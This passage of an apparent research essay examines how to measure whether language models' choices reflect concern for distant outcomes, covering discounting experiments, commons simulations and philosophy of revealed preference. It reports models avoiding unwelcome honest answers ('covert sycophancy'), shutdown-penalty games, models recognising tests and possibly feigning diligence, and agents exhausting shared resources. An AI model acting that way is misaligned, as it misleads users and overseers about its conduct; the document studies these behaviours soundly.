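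A model that avoided errors and did not care about tedium could produce the same pattern, because the tedious tasks all have right answers and the creative ones do not. Eighty conversions offer twice as many chances of a mistake as forty. Testing the model on tedious work that can't go wrong, such as copying out one sentence many times, would help to separate the two explanations.

A second experiment used questions from the website Quora, and the model had to answer the one it picked. Wang and colleagues again used Elo ratings, in which an option that is Δ points ahead of another wins with probability

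P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>)

Questions whose honest answers would probably be unwelcome were rated 310 points lower on average. Such a question would win only about 14% of the time against a similar one with the baseline rating. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to disappoint the user rather than flattering them. Someone who knew only that developers train these models to be honest would not have predicted this avoidance.

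Nearly every model's favourites were "leisure" questions. The researchers created these by letting models write whatever they liked, then working backwards to questions that would call for similar text. In a related exercise, the models wrote 400 free essays, and a language model that sorted them by tone labelled 336 as contemplative. The preference for leisure questions may be little more than this writing habit carried over into the models' choices. Wang and colleagues would still count it as a preference, because they define a preference as any stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whatever produces it.

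In the third experiment, the models chose among professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection covering 44 occupations. They tended to choose scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped each answer after 300 tokens, but nothing in the prompt indicated this, so the models faced the same choice as if they were going to do the whole job.

These experiments measured the models' choices but didn't ask the models to state the same preferences in the abstract, so they can't show how much a model's words differ from the choices it has to carry out. They do show that such choices follow stable patterns, which is necessary for comparing them with stated preferences.

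### What could count as a cost

A person who pays $10 to seal a waste pit can't spend that money on lunch. It is less clear what a model gives up when it picks one option over another. A model that writes "I would donate $10" has no money to donate, and its operator pays for the computing (Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on all 20 models). An ordinary model also carries no fatigue from one conversation to the next.

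On one workable definition, something is a cost to an agent if the agent tends to pick the option with less of it when everything else is equal. The reasoning models often chose longer creative tasks, so length alone is not a cost to them, but a long list of temperature conversions is, because of either the tedium or the possible mistakes. The definition doesn't require the model to feel bored, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models feel anything. They measure effort in output tokens but admit that it may be more complicated than that.

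Having to do the chosen task may burden the model, because its choice then changes what it goes on to do. An experimenter could test whether the work itself drives the choice by telling the model that a separate program will complete whichever list it picks. If the model then chose the longer list as often as the shorter one, its earlier preference for the shorter list must have depended on having to do the work. If it still preferred the shorter list, it might just favour short lists in general.

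A drawback also has to be something that can be traded off against benefits. People accept tedious work for money, so an experimenter can measure how much tedium a benefit is worth to them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to improve models' performance by offering them things they preferred, and found no reliable effect. A model that picks the shorter list when given the choice may not work any harder to earn a shorter list. If that holds generally, models do tend to choose some tasks over others, but offering them the tasks they prefer does little to motivate other work.

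They also cite a game by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which a model could win the most points only by accepting a penalty, such as being shut down. The trade-off is explicit, but the penalty exists only in the game, so a model that gives up points may be trying to avoid shutdown or playing the part of a machine that would.

Having the model carry out its choice has another advantage. In a moral dilemma, a model trained to give good answers can often recognise the respectable option and pick it without giving anything up, much as Colin praised future generations at the town meeting. When the choice is between sorting 40 words and sorting 80, it is much harder to tell which answer would look better. Wang and colleagues argue that their results are therefore less affected by models' ability to recognise that they are being tested. A model could still pick the longer list to seem diligent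 and then sort it carelessly, so a complete test would also check the quality of the work.

### Values are not distances

These studies concern values and tasks in general. They show that what a model says is weak and sometimes useless evidence of what it chooses, and that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the questions. They do not measure how distant an outcome can be and still affect a model's choices.

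Chiu and colleagues compared dilemmas in which an action affects people with dilemmas in which it affects other AI systems, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing scope. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked about seven places higher when people were affected, and privacy about six, so the models' choices depended on who would bear the consequences. But the dilemmas did not systematically vary how far away the same person was in space or time. A model that put care first in every questionnaire and dilemma in these studies would produce the same results whether its care extended to people in the year 3000 or only to next week's patients.

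## Whether distant outcomes move a language model's choices

To learn how far ahead a language model's concern extends, researchers have to change only the date of an outcome. In the tests that come closest to this, the model chooses between a sum of money now and a larger sum later.

### A thousand dollars now or more in five years

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran such a test as part of a wider study of whether models have consistent values. The model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices and used it to find the indifference point, the later sum that the model chooses as often as $1,000 now. If that sum is $1,500 after a year, a dollar in a year is worth about 67 cents to the model today. The values for all the delays form a discount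 curve.

Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's curve with exponential discounting, which uses a constant rate, and with hyperbolic discounting, the flattening curve that psychologists use with Kirby's questionnaire. GPT-4o's curve fitted the hyperbola closely and the exponential poorly. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to fit the hyperbola better and the exponential worse. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, and the researchers note that this form gives more weight to long-term outcomes. They conclude that the larger models “place considerable weight on future value”.

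The shape of the curve is not enough to support this. Suppose a hyperbolic agent values a dollar in a year at 50 cents, and therefore a dollar in five years at 17 cents. An exponential agent that also starts at 50 cents values the dollar in five years at only 3 cents, so the hyperbolic agent is more patient. But an exponential agent with a discount rate of 5% a year values it at 78 cents. The hyperbolic agent would become more patient than this one only for delays of more than about 90 years, eighteen times the longest delay in the test. A model's weight on the next century therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

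The trend across models is also less general than it looks, because the main analysis excluded any model whose choices did not form a consistent curve.

Even a perfectly measured discount curve for money would reveal little about concern for future people, because the answers would track the interest rate. Someone who cared as much about a benefit in five years as about one today would still take $1,000 now over $1,100 in five years if she could invest the money at 5%, since she would have more than $1,100 by then.

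It is also unclear who would receive the money. No one paid anything, and a model may no longer exist when the money is due. Google, for example, retired Gemini 1.5 Pro within two years of its release. A model may therefore be answering for an imagined person. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences.

### Choosing for a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The models chose on behalf of a user, who could spend the money. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. Across all delays, the rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

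| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5's discount rate is nearly constant, as in exponential discounting, while Gemini's falls as the delay grows, as in hyperbolic discounting. But Fish and colleagues note that a high rate at one month could also come from switching costs, the fixed trouble of waiting for and tracking a payment. In one run, Gemini took $100 now over $105 in a month and said the extra $5 was not worth the wait and the mental load.

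A constant discount rate plus a fixed switching cost fits GPT-4o's figures better than a hyperbola does. A hyperbola that matches the model's rate at one year would give 5.1% at five years and 5.9% at one month, where Fish and colleagues found 12.7%. A constant rate of 5.5% plus a fixed cost of 60 cents gives 12.6%, 6.7%, 6.1% and 5.6% for the four delays, all within half a percentage point of the measured figures. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o to illustrate hyperbolic discounting. The two studies used different sums and wording, so neither refutes the other, but the model's discount curve evidently depends on how researchers ask.

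Most of these rates look like ordinary returns on savings or investments, which a sensible adviser would use for a user's money. When Fish and colleagues tried 36 different names for the user, the name made no significant difference to the rates, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation.

Other researchers have found models' choices much less orderly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a smaller sum today and roughly $25, $55 or $85 later. A model that discounts the future should wait more often as the reward for waiting grows and less often as the delay lengthens. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

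### Telling a model to be patient

A single instruction can change how readily some models choose a later payment over an earlier one. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment was 20 cents in the first question and fell by a cent each time, to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model named the first question at which it would choose the later payment.

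The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor, the value of the later payment as a share of an equal earlier one. A model that first chooses to wait at the second question, where the earlier payment is 19 cents, gets 19/20, or 0.95. The least patient answer gets 0.62. They then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" in all their answers, and measured the difference between the average factors under the two instructions. The largest possible difference was 0.33.

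Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came near it. GPT-4o discounted the later payment more, not less, when told to be future-oriented, but its answers to identical prompts varied so much that this may be noise. The two models that did respond also waited more readily when told to act as a finance minister and less readily when told to imagine a national disaster. None of the 12 models changed its answer systematically when told it was a person living in Iran, the USA or Europe.

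The test covers only a narrow range of patience. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 earns about 5%, or roughly 143% a year when compounded. Anyone with a lower annual discount rate should wait at the second question. All 16 models in Fish and colleagues' study would get the top score if they consistently applied their discount rates from that study. The scale therefore separates extreme impatience from everything else, and a model at the top can't score higher even if it becomes more future-oriented.

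A shift across nearly the whole scale shows that two models can adopt an attitude described in the prompt, but not which attitude, if any, they have without the instruction. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model how it had reached its answer, its output stated that it had no use for money and had modelled how people commonly decide. Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the suspicion that such tests measure a model's estimate of human patience.

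### Lives in other countries

Distance in space is harder to define for a model than distance in time, because a model has no home from which to measure it. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless compared the value that models place on lives in different countries. They asked for many choices between outcomes such as different numbers of lives in two countries, estimated a utility (a score for how much the model prefers an outcome) for each, and fitted the curve

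*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* vary by country. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between them.

GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one life in Japan. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Location therefore affected the model's hypothetical choices, but not as distance would, since the model valued lives in all three countries above those nearest an American user.

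The logarithm in the formula also means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Economists find a similar insensitivity to quantity in surveys of people.

Some of the study's outcomes affect the whole world, such as an asteroid strike or a 10% fall in global poverty. The model only picks the description it prefers, so its answers can show that its stated scope extends this far, but not that its revealed scope does.

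### Long tasks and distant goals

News reports about AI often mention a different sort of horizon. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

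The sixteen-hour figure measures a model's ability to complete long tasks, not how far ahead its goals reach. For example, a model might repair a payroll program that would take a programmer two working days. It may finish much sooner, and its goal is met once the program pays everyone correctly. A model could also run a one-line command within a second to move money into a fund for flood defences in 2150, which would serve people more than a century from now.

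Fish and colleagues tested the same models for skill at a long task and willingness to wait, and found that the two did not go together. In one of their simulations, a model set prices over 100 rounds in a market that kept changing. Each round was a separate session, and the model could leave notes for the next one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview anticipated the changes closely in 10 of the 12 easiest runs, while GPT-5 adapted its prices far less effectively. Yet GPT-5 was much more patient than Gemini with the user's money.

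Whether a model can achieve a distant goal still depends on its ability. A model that loses track of its work after an hour could hardly carry out a plan for the next decade, even if it had one. A longer time horizon makes goals further in the future achievable, but it doesn't show that a model has such goals.

### Leaving something for later

Simulations of shared resources seem to offer better evidence, because an agent that takes more now leaves less for later. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, several language models share a fishery. If they catch too much in one month, too few fish remain to restock it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the experiment over 12 simulated months. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o kept the fishery going, while GPT-4o-mini and the Llama and Qwen models typically destroyed it within a month or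 two.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares models with people in a similar world, where players pick apples that regrow. Groups of language models used up all the apples in fewer than 250 steps. Groups of people usually finished with apples left, so the researchers gave them a harder version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. They did not run this version with models because the apples would not have lasted long enough. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) found similar overuse in a simulated energy supply, where groups of models drew so much energy that they left less for their own later operation. The researchers calculated what a single planner would have done to check whether sustained use was possible.

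In another version of the fishery, five agents can propose laws, penalise large catches and expel members. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) varied how many agents the fish could feed. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. They voiced ethical concern throughout, and in some runs they sacrificed others and themselves. But how readily they made sacrifices depended on how scarce the fish were and on a single sentence in the prompt, so their expressions of concern were a poor guide to what they would give up.

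These groups could hold back for entirely selfish reasons, because agents who save fish in March can catch them in April. In Hauser and colleagues' game with people, each generation handed its pool to strangers and never played again. In a comparable test for models, the experimenter would replace all the agents after one month and tell them this in advance. The experimenter would also tell half of the groups that other agents will inherit the fishery and the other half that it will close. Any difference in catches between the two halves would measure concern for successors.

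The successors would still be programs in a simulation, and a simulated year may last only minutes. The shared stock in the game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) represents the planet's biosphere, but emptying it harms no real plant or animal. None of these experiments tests planetary or far-future outcomes with real consequences.

Such a test looks feasible. Economists in Mannheim let residents pay to withdraw European carbon allowances, and researchers could make a withdrawal depend on a model's work. A model might choose between converting a list of 40 temperatures, with no withdrawal, and converting a list of 80, after which the researchers would withdraw an allowance for one tonne. In a second condition, they would withdraw the allowance whichever list the model chose. If the model chose the longer list more often in the first condition, the climate benefit would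 have influenced its choice. The model would need some reason to believe the offer, such as a record of earlier withdrawals. A positive result would not show whether near or distant warming influenced the model, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the air next year as well as in the year 3000.

### Goals that a model brings to the task

Safety researchers have found that consequences beyond the current conversation affect some models' choices. To interpret this effect, one has to know whether the prompt gave the model its distant goal or the model would have acted on that goal anyway.

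Models can easily adopt an assigned time horizon. When Fish and colleagues told 15 of their models which annual interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, the models chose correctly between 94% and 100% of the time. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) told models to judge policies by people's long-term interests, and to score a yes vote and a no vote on each policy for six five-year periods, up to 30 years ahead. The third decade affects those scores because the instructions require it, and a model that follows instructions would have left it out if asked only about the next five years.

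If a model values an outcome without being told to, that outcome should still affect its choices when the request doesn't mention it. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers a useful way to find such values. It told models to send money to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often each model tried before giving up. The instruction was the same for every recipient, but all the models tried harder for some recipients than for others. They also tended to persist longer for recipients they had rated more highly on a scale from 0 to 100, so in this case what models said helped to predict what they did.

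Some of the differences had little to do with the recipient. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient, even though the researchers had also tested the recipients they chose as direct targets. The choice apparently made them more persistent.

No money was transferred, and the recipients did not differ systematically in distance. But researchers could easily adapt the method by naming one fund that will repair a village's well next year and another that will repair it in 200 years. If a model persisted equally for both funds but gave up sooner on one it knew would repair nothing, its effort would depend on an outcome 200 years away that nobody had told it to value.

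*Story Imprinting* (2026) studies whether AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble. It presents models with 24 choices, each between a charity focused on the future and one focused on the present, and compares their recommendations with their stated beliefs. This tests the effect of distance directly, but the charities are fictional, and the model gives up nothing by recommending one.

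Even a well-designed test may not show whether an agent cares about a distant outcome or has guessed that its user does. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest supplier of batteries, and that supplier's brochure mentions that its waste will leak into a river in 200 years. If the agent picks a more expensive supplier, either explanation is possible. Researchers could add that the user knows about the leak and wants the lowest price regardless. An agent that still picked the more expensive supplier, or at least spent effort looking for a clean one that matched the lowest price, would be acting on a goal that the user had not given it.

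That goal may still have come from the developers, if they rewarded the model for considering future generations. The test can show whether the model now acts on the distant outcome when nobody in the conversation asks it to.

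## Should measurement rest on choices or on statements?

If a survey asked people whether they care about the year 3000, most would probably say yes. If it asked them to pay for something that helps the year 3000, they would divide. This suggests a simple argument:

1. A measure of goal scope should distinguish agents whose goals guide them differently.
2. Statements of distant concern cost almost nothing, and nearly every speaker can make them.
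3. Choices with a cost differ between agents whose goals differ.
4. Researchers should therefore measure goal scope by choices.

Suppose that 10% of a town's residents would act for the sake of people a thousand years from now. Of these residents, 98% say they care about those people, but so do 88% of the others. Hearing a resident say it therefore raises the chance that she would act from 10% to only 11%. Suppose also that 70% of those who would act pay $10 when asked, while 20% of the others pay for other reasons. A payment then raises the chance from 10% to 28%. This is far from proof, but it is much better evidence than the statement.

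On the same figures, a resident who says that she does not care has less than a 2% chance of belonging to the tenth. Her denial is quite informative, perhaps because it risks her neighbours' disapproval. Statements of concern are weak evidence because they are common and carry little social risk, so a statement that is rare and socially risky can be informative.

The argument is about evidence and doesn't imply that goals consist of choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates three things people mean by the theory: a research programme that derives economists' utility functions from choices, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that a preference is only a pattern in choices. If goals were only patterns in choices, premise 3 would be true by definition, and no goal could explain a choice. Saying that a diner chose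 the vegetarian dish because she prefers it would mean that she chose it because she chose it. The argument is more interesting if a goal is something in the agent that helps produce its choices.

### What a choice leaves open

The economist Amartya Sen criticized the reliance on choices in a 1973 paper and again in *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977). In the later paper, he raised two objections to identifying preferences with choices. Choices are not the only source of information about what people prefer, and a choice can be a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be just one.

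Sen mainly objected to inferring people's welfare from their choices. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who is sickened by knowing about torture feels sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it has a commitment. If she acts on that commitment, her choice doesn't indicate that she will be better off. The distinction matters less for goal scope, because a resident who pays for a seal that will protect a village in a thousand years is acting for the village's sake whether she is moved by sympathy or commitment. A measure based on feelings would miss her if she had only the commitment.

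Beliefs are a more serious problem for premise 3. Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice and Welfare* (2012) about the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, but she is alive and he could have eloped with her. Anyone who inferred his preference from his choice would conclude that he would rather die than live with Juliet, when in fact he chose to die because he mistakenly believed she was dead.

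The same thing can happen with the far future, and no number of further choices need put it right. Suppose that a person pays a cost *c* for a benefit in the year 3000 whenever

*w* × *p* × *B* > *c*

where *B* is the size of the benefit in dollars, *p* is how much she thinks her payment raises its probability, and *w* is the weight she gives to a dollar's worth of benefit to someone living then, compared with a dollar of her own. Anna has a *w* of 1, but she thinks that her payment has only a one-in-a-million chance of working. Boris has a *w* of one millionth and is sure that his payment will work. The product *w* × *p* is the same for both, so they make the same choice at every price and for every size of benefit. To pay $10, each needs a benefit worth more than $10 million.

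An experimenter can tell Anna and Boris apart only by changing what they believe. If Anna also became sure that her payment would work, she would pay $10 for a benefit worth $11, while Boris would still need his $10 million.

The economist Decancq doubts that beliefs matter much in everyday economics, since they stay fixed in most applications. That is a fair point about choices such as tea or coffee, where people mostly agree on what the options are. But people's beliefs about whether they can affect the year 3000 may differ by a factor of a million, as Anna's and Boris's do.

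### Describing options as the agent sees them

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the choice-based view in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that economists have to take account of beliefs, but only when they describe the options. In her example, which Beck repeats, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who records that Sam chose wasabi will predict his next meal badly, but will do better by recording that he chose what he took to be avocado cream. The economist need not mention anything in Sam's mind apart from that belief.

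According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions for a good description. It must fit what the agent believes about her options, and it must include any feature she perceives that affects her choice. A feature affects her choice if, in some situation, believing it absent would lead her to choose differently.

The condition about features is nearly the same as the test for revealed scope. A benefit in the year 3000 belongs in the description of Ruth's options only if she would sometimes choose differently once she stopped believing in it.

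Beck objects that Thoma gives no reason why some believed features matter to the description while others don't. The obvious reason is that the agent's motives depend on the features that matter. An economist who follows Thoma's rule is then still collecting information about motives, so the rule can't keep economics free of them. This is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to do without motives, but researchers who study goal scope want to know which distant outcomes motivate an agent. If Beck is right, they can use Thoma's rule to find out.

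Both philosophers agree that a choice is hard to interpret without knowing the chooser's beliefs, and the usual way to learn someone's beliefs is to ask. Economists can sometimes check the answers by offering a bet. Nobody could collect on a bet about the year 3000, but economists could offer one on earlier evidence about that outcome, such as what next year's survey of the pit will find. A measure based on choices therefore needs statements too, but these are about what the agent expects to happen, and she has less reason to make them flattering than statements about what she cares about.

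### Effects that nobody can foresee

Someone who cares about the year 3000 might reasonably think she can't do anything for it. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea whether their actions will do more good than harm over all of time. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he reasons that an action that affects who is born has enormous effects that nobody can trace, and that many actions that look trivial help cause such actions. He concludes that the consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

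Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of pausing to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys home, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a shift of a few seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly an effect of helping the old lady.

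The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that an action's effects fade with time, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this because an action changes the identities of more people in each generation. She also rejects the hope that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If *n* independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the expected size of the total is about √(2*n*/π), which grows with *n*. With 10,000 effects, each as important as helping one old lady, the total would typically be about 80 units, and nobody could know in advance whether it would be good or bad.

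Greaves nevertheless thinks that people can decide sensibly in such cases. They have no more reason to expect a given unforeseeable effect from helping than from walking on, so only the foreseeable effects contribute to the difference between the options' expected values.

Lenman answers that this treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of equal probabilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not red, or one in ten, because there are ten colours. Greaves accepts that no general rule of this kind works but finds assigning equal probabilities much less troublesome in cases like the old lady's.

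If she is right, someone could value people in the year 3000 as highly as their own neighbours and still act, in nearly everything they do, like someone who ignores them. The distant effects of their commute and shopping are equally unknown whichever option they choose, so those effects never change their decisions. This can be true even of someone who doesn't judge actions by their consequences alone, since cluelessness may threaten other ethical views as well, as Friederich (2025) points out in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*.

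Greaves thinks a harder kind of cluelessness arises where the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Suppose a fund would pay for deeper wells. Richer harvests could leave later generations better off, but the wells could also drain the groundwater they will need. Because there are specific reasons on each side, treating the two outcomes as equally likely would be arbitrary. A person could refuse to contribute because she cares about the people of the year 3000 and fears harming them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave people clueless more often than she allows.

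A person may also think that her own act is too small to matter. Suppose that sealing a pit takes 1,000 gifts of $10 and is worth $1 million to the village. A resident who thinks that the number of other gifts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,999 has one chance in 2,000 of giving the gift that decides whether the pit is sealed. The expected benefit of her gift is $500, fifty times its cost. But she may keep her money because her gift will almost certainly change nothing. She then makes the same choice as a neighbour who wouldn't give $10 even if that alone would save the well.

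### Offering a lever

Researchers can address all these cases by giving the agent an action that it believes will produce the distant effect, and then varying only that effect. In the case of the pit, the town could tell a resident that a rich donor will pay for the rest of the seal if she gives $10, and that otherwise there will be no seal. It could show her the signed agreement and the engineers' report. Her gift alone would then decide whether the pit is sealed, so she couldn't excuse herself by saying that it is too small.

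A good lever also deals with the simpler kind of cluelessness. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear reason to think it more likely under one course of action than another, even if it is improbable under both. A seal built to last a thousand years has a foreseeable effect on the village's water in the year 3000, although nobody can foresee who will be drinking it. The best way to avoid the harder kind is to choose a lever that does one useful thing and little else, which makes a seal better than a fund for wells.

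Researchers still have to check that the agent believes the offer. They could ask each resident beforehand how likely she thinks such a seal is to last, because otherwise disbelief would look like indifference.

The offer may also change what a resident cares about. If she has never thought about the year 3000, she may start to care about it while reading the engineers' report. Her payment shows how she chooses once someone has drawn her attention to it, which may be a poor guide to how she would otherwise have used the money.

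No experiment can test whether people would act on their concern for an outcome if they never have a way to affect it. Suppose a mason in the year 1300 prayed every night for the people who would live a thousand years later. He knew of nothing else he could do for them, and nobody can go back to offer him a choice. Beck raises a similar difficulty for the view that preferences are patterns in choices. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. Someone who saw her only on ordinary days could conclude that she always prefers coffee, which would fit every choice he had seen but misdescribe how she decides.

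The mason's choices likewise don't show whether he would have given a month's wages for the year 2300 or not even a penny. Any claim about what he would have done is a prediction, and the evidence for it can include his prayers, what he told his friends, and how he treated people fifty years ahead, whom he could help. His revealed scope for the year 2300 is unknown, so it would be a mistake to record it as zero.

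A living person like Ruth is easier to test, because somebody can still make her an offer. With a language model, researchers can write a lever into a prompt and repeat the test a thousand times without the model remembering earlier runs. But the model may treat the donor and the pit as fictional.

### What no purchase shows

Premise 2 is about statements of concern, which can contain information that choices don't. In 1967 the American economist John Krutilla pointed out that some people get satisfaction from knowing that a wilderness exists, though they would be appalled to find themselves in it. They don't buy tickets or hiking boots to visit it, so their spending doesn't show that they value it. Economists now call this non-use value. It includes the value people place on leaving something to later generations, which is very close to a concern for distant outcomes.

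Donations are a poor measure of how much people care about a public good. If ten million people would each give up $5 to keep a valley wild, the valley is worth $50 million to them. But each of them benefits if enough others give, whether or not she does, so many will give nothing, and the donations will understate how much they care. The climate of the year 3000 is also a public good, with the added difficulty that most of the people who will live in it haven't been born and can't yet pay.

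American courts faced this question after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for damage claims, asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether surveys could measure the loss to people who would never visit the Alaskan coast. In 1993 the panel concluded that surveys meeting strict conditions could produce estimates reliable enough to be a court's starting point. Interviewers should preferably talk to people face to face, ask them to vote for or against a programme at a stated price, and remind them that paying would leave them less money for other things. The panel also wanted evidence that the answers varied with the size of the damage.

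A defender of premise 2 could reply that these conditions support it. The panel accepted statements only after making them resemble choices, with a price and a budget, and even then people tend to promise more than they pay. The premise does hold for bare professions of concern such as "I care about the people of the year 3000," which are weak evidence. But researchers shouldn't extend it to everything people say, because "I would vote for the seal if it added $40 to my taxes" is rather better evidence.

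Statements also help researchers interpret choices they have already observed. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's aims or values. In his example, a dinner guest takes an apple when the basket holds two but takes nothing when it holds only one. She leaves the last apple to be polite, as anyone at the table could explain, but her choices alone look like a reversal of her preference between an apple and nothing.

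A resident may seem just as erratic if she pays for the seal when it is the only appeal but refuses when the town is also collecting for a hospice. If she explains that she gives to one cause a month and puts dying neighbours first, her choices make sense, and her concern for the distant village is real but ranks lower. Her explanation could be wrong, but a researcher could test it by offering her the seal again in a month with no other appeal.

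### Using both kinds of evidence together

Economists who study transport and the environment have a method for combining what people choose with what they say they would choose. They assume that the same preferences lie behind both but that the two kinds of answer contain different amounts of noise. The probability that someone picks an option over its alternative is then

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*μ*Δ</sup>)

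where Δ is how much more she values the option and *μ* is the scale, which is larger when choices follow the values more closely. At *μ* = 0 she picks at random. Researchers estimate one set of values from all the data, with a separate scale for the survey and for the real choices.

Each source compensates for weaknesses in the other. Real choices tie the estimates to money that people have spent, but in real markets many features vary together or hardly at all. A survey can offer combinations that nobody sells. In 1994 Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams combined the two sources to study how people choose waterside recreation sites in Alberta. The surveys and the actual trips seemed to indicate different preferences when analyzed separately, but the preferences were similar once the model allowed for the difference in scale.

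The method could use survey answers to predict whether people would pay for distant outcomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a benefit in 10 years adds 3.0 to *μ*Δ in a survey but only 1.5 when people pay real money, so the survey's scale is twice as large. If a benefit in 1,000 years adds 0.4 in the same survey, the model predicts that it would add 0.2 with real money. If 20% of people pay for a seal that helps nobody, about 23% should pay for one that helps in 1,000 years.

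The prediction is reliable only if the ratio between survey and real choices is the same at 1,000 years as at 10. The gap could easily be wider at 1,000 years, because a survey about the distant future gives people more room to describe the person they would like to be. Real choices at 50 and 100 years would show whether the ratio stays steady over the distances researchers can check.

### Other things one might want to know

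Premise 1 determines what the measure is for, but someone may care less about what guides an agent now than about what it would do with more power. For example, a town clerk who has never been able to affect anything beyond next year's budget may be about to become a minister, or a developer may be deciding whether to give a language model control of real funds. In both cases, choices involving $10 are useful but limited evidence.

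Researchers can test the effect of greater power by raising the stakes in steps and checking whether distant outcomes still influence a person's choices. But there is a limit to the stakes they can offer. They can't give a clerk control of a national budget to see what she would do with it, so her stated plans and her answers to imagined cases may be the only direct evidence at that scale.

Choices that cost money are also hard to compare between people. A surgeon and a pensioner may give the same weight to the year 3000, but $10 is a coffee and a sandwich to her and a day's food to him. If she pays and he refuses, the difference comes from their wealth rather than their goals. A measure meant to compare their goals has to consider the cost relative to what each person has.

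One may also want to know what an agent endorses. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes the passage that gave *Rational Fools* its title. In it, Sen says economists expect a single ranking of outcomes to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done and describe his actual choices. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thinks a person with no use for the distinctions between interests, welfare, judgments and choices must be a bit of a fool.

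Hausman would rather keep one concept of preference, a ranking that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. As Decancq explains, Hausman then uses beliefs and constraints to get from the ranking to a choice. Hausman would treat Ruth's approval of helping the year 3000 as one part of her ranking, outweighed by other parts, while Sen could treat it as a separate ranking. On either view, a citizens' assembly that wants to know which policies people think are right for later generations has good reason to ask them rather than infer their views from their pension contributions.

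Weakness of will sharpens the difference between guidance and endorsement. Emil, who means to pay every month and doesn't, looks indifferent if researchers count his payments but committed if they count the times he has signed up for a contribution that is hard to cancel. Because these choices conflict, researchers who rely on choices have to say whether they mean those an agent makes in advance, when it can still bind itself, or those it makes on the day. Choices made in advance show part of what the agent endorses without requiring researchers to rely on its word.

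### Agents that know about the test

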